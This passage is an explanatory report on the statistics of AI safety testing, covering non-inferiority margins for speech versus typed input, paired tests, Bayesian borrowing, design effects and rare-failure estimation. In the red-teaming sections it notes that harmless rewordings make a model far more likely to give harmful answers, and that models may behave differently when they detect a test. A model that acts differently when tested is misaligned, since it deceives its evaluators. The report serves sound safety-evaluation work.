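### Showing that speech is not much worse than text

The developer may only want to show that speech is nearly as safe as typing. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a very small test would rarely find one. The developer has to choose a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest drop in safety it would accept, and then rule out a larger drop.

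Under EMA's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), the company calculates a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the two treatments, and the whole interval has to lie on the acceptable side of the margin. If the margin for the assistant is half a percentage point, an interval from −0.4 to +0.2 points passes. An interval from −0.7 to +0.3 points fails, even though it includes zero.

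The company has to set the margin before the trial and should base it on how much extra harm it judges acceptable. If a trial of feasible size can't rule out a difference that matters, EMA wants the company to admit this instead of choosing a margin it can achieve. The same rule would stop an AI developer from choosing a two-point margin just because it had recorded only a few hundred requests.

A poor test makes non-inferiority easier to show. If every request is so blatantly harmful that any model would refuse it in any form, speech will look as safe as text. Drug companies can guard against this by including a placebo group, because a trial that can't distinguish a working drug from a placebo provides little evidence about how two similar drugs compare. An AI developer could include a version of the assistant with deliberately weakened refusals and check that the test detects the weakness.

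### Why paired tests need fewer cases

Some requests are harder to refuse than others. If the developer uses different requests for typing and speech, one set may be harder by chance. A paired test removes this source of error, so only the requests with different results in the two settings add uncertainty. If the settings are equally safe, the number of requests needed is roughly:

*n* = 7.85 × *d* / *m*²

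Here *d* is the share of requests with different results and *m* is the margin. The constant 7.85 gives a 2.5 percent risk of wrongly passing when the true difference equals the margin, and an 80 percent chance of passing when there is no true difference.

Suppose the assistant refuses 99 percent of requests in both settings and the margin is half a percentage point. With separate sets of requests, *d* is 1.98 percent, so the developer needs about 6,200 requests in each setting. If the developer uses the same requests in both settings and half of the failures in each occur on the same requests, *d* falls to 1 percent and about 3,100 requests are enough. Doubling the margin to one point would reduce that number to about 785.

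Real tests show a similar reduction in the number of questions needed. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared pairs of language models on the same questions and found that the unpaired method typically needed 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one. Kotawala also warns that people using three common formulas and calculators can mistakenly get half the required number, because they apply the correction for pairing to a figure that covers the variation in only one of the two groups.

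*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) compares models with and without an added safety layer and calculates that it needs 197 risky conversations per model to detect a change about as large as one from 90 to 95 percent. The simple formula for one group gives this number. By Kotawala's analysis, 197 is enough if the paired results have a correlation of at least 0.5, but with no correlation the study would need about 393. A fall from 99 to 97 percent would be even harder to detect.

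### Counting some of the old tests

The developer could also count some of its typed tests towards the claim about speech. FDA's draft *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026) includes examples of borrowing data from earlier trials in this way. E11A, the guideline on extending adult evidence to children, includes advice on how to do it.

Bayesian methods start from a prior, which describes what the developer believes about the failure rate before the new tests. A common choice is a beta distribution, written with two numbers. Under the flat prior, Beta(1, 1), every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. Each failure then adds 1 to the first number, and each success adds 1 to the second.

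Suppose the developer counts only the worst answers as failures, such as complete instructions for a weapon, and finds 3 in 10,000 typed tests. It doubts that these results fully apply to speech, so it gives them a tenth of their weight. They count as 0.3 failures and 999.7 successes, and the prior for speech is Beta(1.3, 1000.7).

The developer now runs 300 speech tests and finds no failures, which changes the distribution to Beta(1.3, 1300.7). The 95 percent upper bound is about 0.27 percent, compared with 1 percent from the speech tests alone. The developer would need about 1,100 speech tests with no failures to get the same bound without borrowing.

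The discounted typed data count as about 1,000 tests here, more than three times as many as the new speech tests. The European Medicines Agency's text of E11A calls this the effective sample size of the old data, and says companies should work it out in advance and compare it with the amount of new data. A reviewer who saw only the 0.27 percent figure might not realise that most of the evidence came from typed tests.

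The one-tenth weight is also a guess. E11A suggests a tipping-point analysis, which finds the weight at which the conclusion changes. If the pass mark were an upper bound of 0.5 percent, speech would pass as long as the typed data had at least about a thirtieth of their full weight. The conclusion would therefore hold even if the right weight were only about a third of the developer's guess.

### When the old tests are misleading

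Suppose instead that 6 of the 300 speech tests fail, a failure rate of 2 percent. The same prior gives an estimate of only 0.56 percent, because the 1,000 typed tests, nearly all of which passed, outweigh the 300 spoken ones.

Clinical trials can go wrong in the same way. *WOW* (2025) gives an invented example in which 46.6 percent of patients respond to a treatment and 43.5 percent respond in the control group, a difference that isn't statistically significant. When the analysts add older control patients, of whom only 40 percent responded, the control group's response rate falls and the difference becomes significant by the usual threshold.

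E11A describes a possible remedy, a robust mixture prior. One part of the mixture uses the old data, and the other mostly ignores them. The weight on the first part represents how plausible the company finds the extrapolation before the trial. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) similarly interprets the weight on the other part as the chance that the old and new data conflict. A developer that weights the two parts equally therefore thinks its results from typed input are as likely as not to mislead it about speech.

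The speech tests then change these weights. The chance of six failures in 300 tests is about 1 in 4,900 under the prior based on typing and 1 in 301 under the flat prior. Because the result is about 16 times as likely under the flat prior, the weight on the typed data falls from 50 percent to about 6 percent, and the estimate returns to about 2.2 percent. This is slightly above the 2 percent observed in the speech tests because the flat prior counts as one extra failure and one extra success.

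| Speech tests that failed, out of 300 | Estimate using the discounted typed data | Weight left on the typed data in the mixture | Estimate using the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (0%) | 0.10% | 99.5% | 0.10% |
| 3 (1%) | 0.33% | 81% | 0.52% |
| 6 (2%) | 0.56% | 6% | 2.2% |

The mixture costs very little when the settings agree. After 300 clean speech tests, the upper bound is 0.28 percent instead of 0.27.

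The middle row is less reassuring because the typed data keep 81 percent of the weight, even though three failures in 300 is more than 30 times the typed failure rate. The estimate is about half the observed rate. This is partly because the flat prior treats a failure rate of 60 percent as just as likely as 1 percent, so it doesn't predict three failures well either.

E11A warns that the second part of the mixture shouldn't put too much weight on implausible values. The developer could replace the flat prior with Beta(1, 49), which has an average failure rate of 2 percent. After three failures, the typed data would keep only 14 percent of the weight, and the estimate would be 1.0 percent. The upper bound after a clean run would be looser, however, at 0.40 percent.

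Because these choices matter so much, E11A asks companies to specify the method in advance, test how it behaves when old and new data conflict, and always report an analysis of the new data alone. It also allows companies to relax some requirements if they can justify it, for example by using a wider non-inferiority margin than adult trials would. This is reasonable because looser requirements mean fewer sick children have to be enrolled.

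Borrowing from typed results is hardly worth the trouble for refusals, because the developer can run another 800 speech tests for a few dollars. It would save much more for the crisis claim, where clinicians have to rate every reply, but typed results are also least likely to apply there.

### Three conditions for drawing conclusions from tests

All of these calculations assume that the tests resemble real use. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, sets out three conditions that a safety test has to meet before its results can support a claim about a released model. (Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail.)

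1. **Statistical sufficiency.** There are enough tests to detect a difference that matters.
2. **Distributional validity.** The test requests represent the ones the model will receive after release.
3. **Structural generalisation.** A model that passes would also behave safely when users express the same requests in other ways.

On the first condition, Kaur compared eight public test sets, the largest of which has 2,100 items. Seven of the eight have the 299 items needed for a run with no failures to be convincing evidence against a failure rate of 1 percent, but none has the 2,995 needed for a rate of 0.1 percent. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1 percent would have a 59 percent chance of a perfect score on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests.

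Comparing two models takes more tests. An 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent would take about 3,700 requests for each model, and none of the eight sets is that large. This compares only the sizes of the sets, because they measure different things. One mostly checks whether models refuse harmless requests, and another is a multiple-choice quiz.

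To examine the second condition, Kaur compared two of the test sets with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. The test requests were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. This is expected, since the test sets imitate attackers, and nobody has published a large collection of real attacks to compare them with. Still, if failures occur mainly with a kind of request that the test leaves out, we can't use a test with no failures to set an upper limit on how often the model will fail in use.

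There is good evidence that models often fail to meet the third condition. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model rewrite harmful requests in 25 ordinary ways, without any tricks. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was less than one in a million with the original wording, but 19 percent with one of the rewordings. A developer that tested only the original wording would have badly underestimated the risk, however many times it repeated the test.

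Kaur thinks outside testing organisations and company policies currently address the third condition more directly than the other two. A bridging study has to meet all three in the new setting, and it also has to account for models that behave differently when they detect a test.

### Why similar requests are not independent tests

The 3/*n* bound holds only if each test provides separate information. Suppose the developer writes 30 harmful requests and records each in 10 voices. That makes 300 recordings, but if the assistant refuses a request in one voice, it will probably refuse it in the others too.

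Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*

Here *k* is the number of tests in each group of similar ones and *r* is the correlation within a group. With 10 voices (*k* = 10) and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 300 recordings provide about as much information as 158 independent tests, and the upper bound after a run with no failures rises from 1 percent to about 1.9 percent. With a correlation of 0.5, they provide only as much as about 55 tests, and the bound is above 5 percent. Kaur treats this as a rough method and recommends a statistical model of the groups for the final figures.

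When two systems' weaknesses are concentrated in particular subjects, allowing for similarity within subjects can greatly increase the number of questions needed to distinguish them. For one pair of models in Kotawala's study, the number rose from 432 to 13,621.

Recording many voices is still worthwhile because it shows whether the assistant handles different speakers. But the developer shouldn't count each voice as a new test of whether the assistant refuses. The developer should report the number of distinct requests as well as the number of recordings, and use its own results to estimate the correlation between recordings of the same request.

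Published results often omit this information. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a 2023 model, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. That share would be closer to what users experience than the share of prompts.

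Attack tests need even more care, because an expert who tries a hundred versions of a request, learning from each refusal, has run one campaign, not a hundred independent tests. If ten separate teams attack the speech assistant and all fail, the 95 percent upper bound on the chance that another such team would succeed is about 26 percent.

### Failures too rare to find by sampling

Some failures are so harmful that even a very low rate is unacceptable. For example, Buhl and colleagues' limit for an event that kills 1,000 people or more is one in ten million per year. The assistant in the running example receives 120,000 seriously harmful requests a year. If any of them could lead to such an event, the chance per request would have to be below about one in 1.2 trillion. Showing this with clean tests alone would take about 3.6 trillion tests. These would cost around $25 billion at Cartagena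 and Teixeira's price, and nobody could write that many different requests.

Kaur asks how much a run of tests with no failures should change the odds between two possibilities: that the model fails at some worrying rate, and that it fails half as often. If the worrying rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 tests with no failures can't double the odds in favour of the lower rate.

One observed failure can be much more informative than a clean run, meaning one with no failures. If a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would be worrying, a single failure in 520 tests carries about 26 times as much evidence as a clean run. If the worrying rate is 1 percent, the clean run carries more. A developer that finds one catastrophic answer in a small study should therefore take it very seriously, even if the average looks excellent.

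Asking each question only once also misses rare failures, because language models choose their words partly at random. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. Only 1.6 percent of the requests led to a harmful answer when the model gave its most likely reply, but 74 percent led to at least one when the researchers drew 10,000 random replies to each request. An assistant with millions of users will receive similar requests many times, so some harmful answers will reach people.

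### What else could count as evidence

Researchers can estimate how often some rare failures happen without waiting for them to occur. Angell and colleagues did this with importance sampling. They weakened a model's refusals by altering its internal activity, collected harmful replies from the weakened version, and adjusted for how likely the original model was to write each one. If the original was a hundredth as likely as the weakened version to write a reply, that reply counted as a hundredth of a failure. They could estimate failure rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies.

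This method needs access to the model's weights and uses another AI model to detect harmful replies. Angell and colleagues tried it only on single messages to models that don't reason before answering.

The methods are improving quickly. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), Liu, Didier and colleagues avoid the weakened version by repeatedly concentrating on half-written replies that seem to be heading towards failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) extends rare-failure estimates to a model that acts as an agent, but only for one fixed input. A developer would still need to know which inputs to expect, so these methods help with Kaur's first condition much more than with the second.

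Skilled attackers can also provide stronger evidence than a long list of fixed requests, if someone has measured how good they are. Kaur gives an invented example of a team that breaks 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. When the worrying failure rate is 0.1 percent, one failed attack by this team is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 passed tests from a fixed list. If the team broke both kinds of model equally often, a failed attack would provide no evidence. Developers should therefore try the attack on a model known to have the weakness and report how often it works, which almost none of them do.

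A developer can also test the safeguards separately. Suppose the developer shows that the model gives a harmful reply to at most 1 in 1,000 requests and that a filter misses at most 1 in 100 harmful replies. If the two fail independently, a harmful reply reaches the user in at most 1 in 100,000 requests. The developer could support this with about 3,300 tests without a failure, compared with nearly 300,000 if they tested the whole system.

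The weak point is the assumption that the model and the filter fail independently. An unusual phrasing might get past both, and speech could cause both to fail if they rely on the same faulty transcript. The developer should test the filter on harmful replies that the model actually produced, including replies to garbled recordings, and use a lower estimate of the filter's value if the two tend to fail together.

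For the most catastrophic harms, much of the evidence has to come from outside refusal tests. A developer might show that the model doesn't know enough to help build a weapon, or that an attacker would still need materials and skills that are hard to get. Evidence about what the model knows may carry over to speech better than a refusal rate does, because adding speech input doesn't by itself give the model new knowledge. Giving the model a browser would weaken this evidence, since the model could then look up what it doesn't know.
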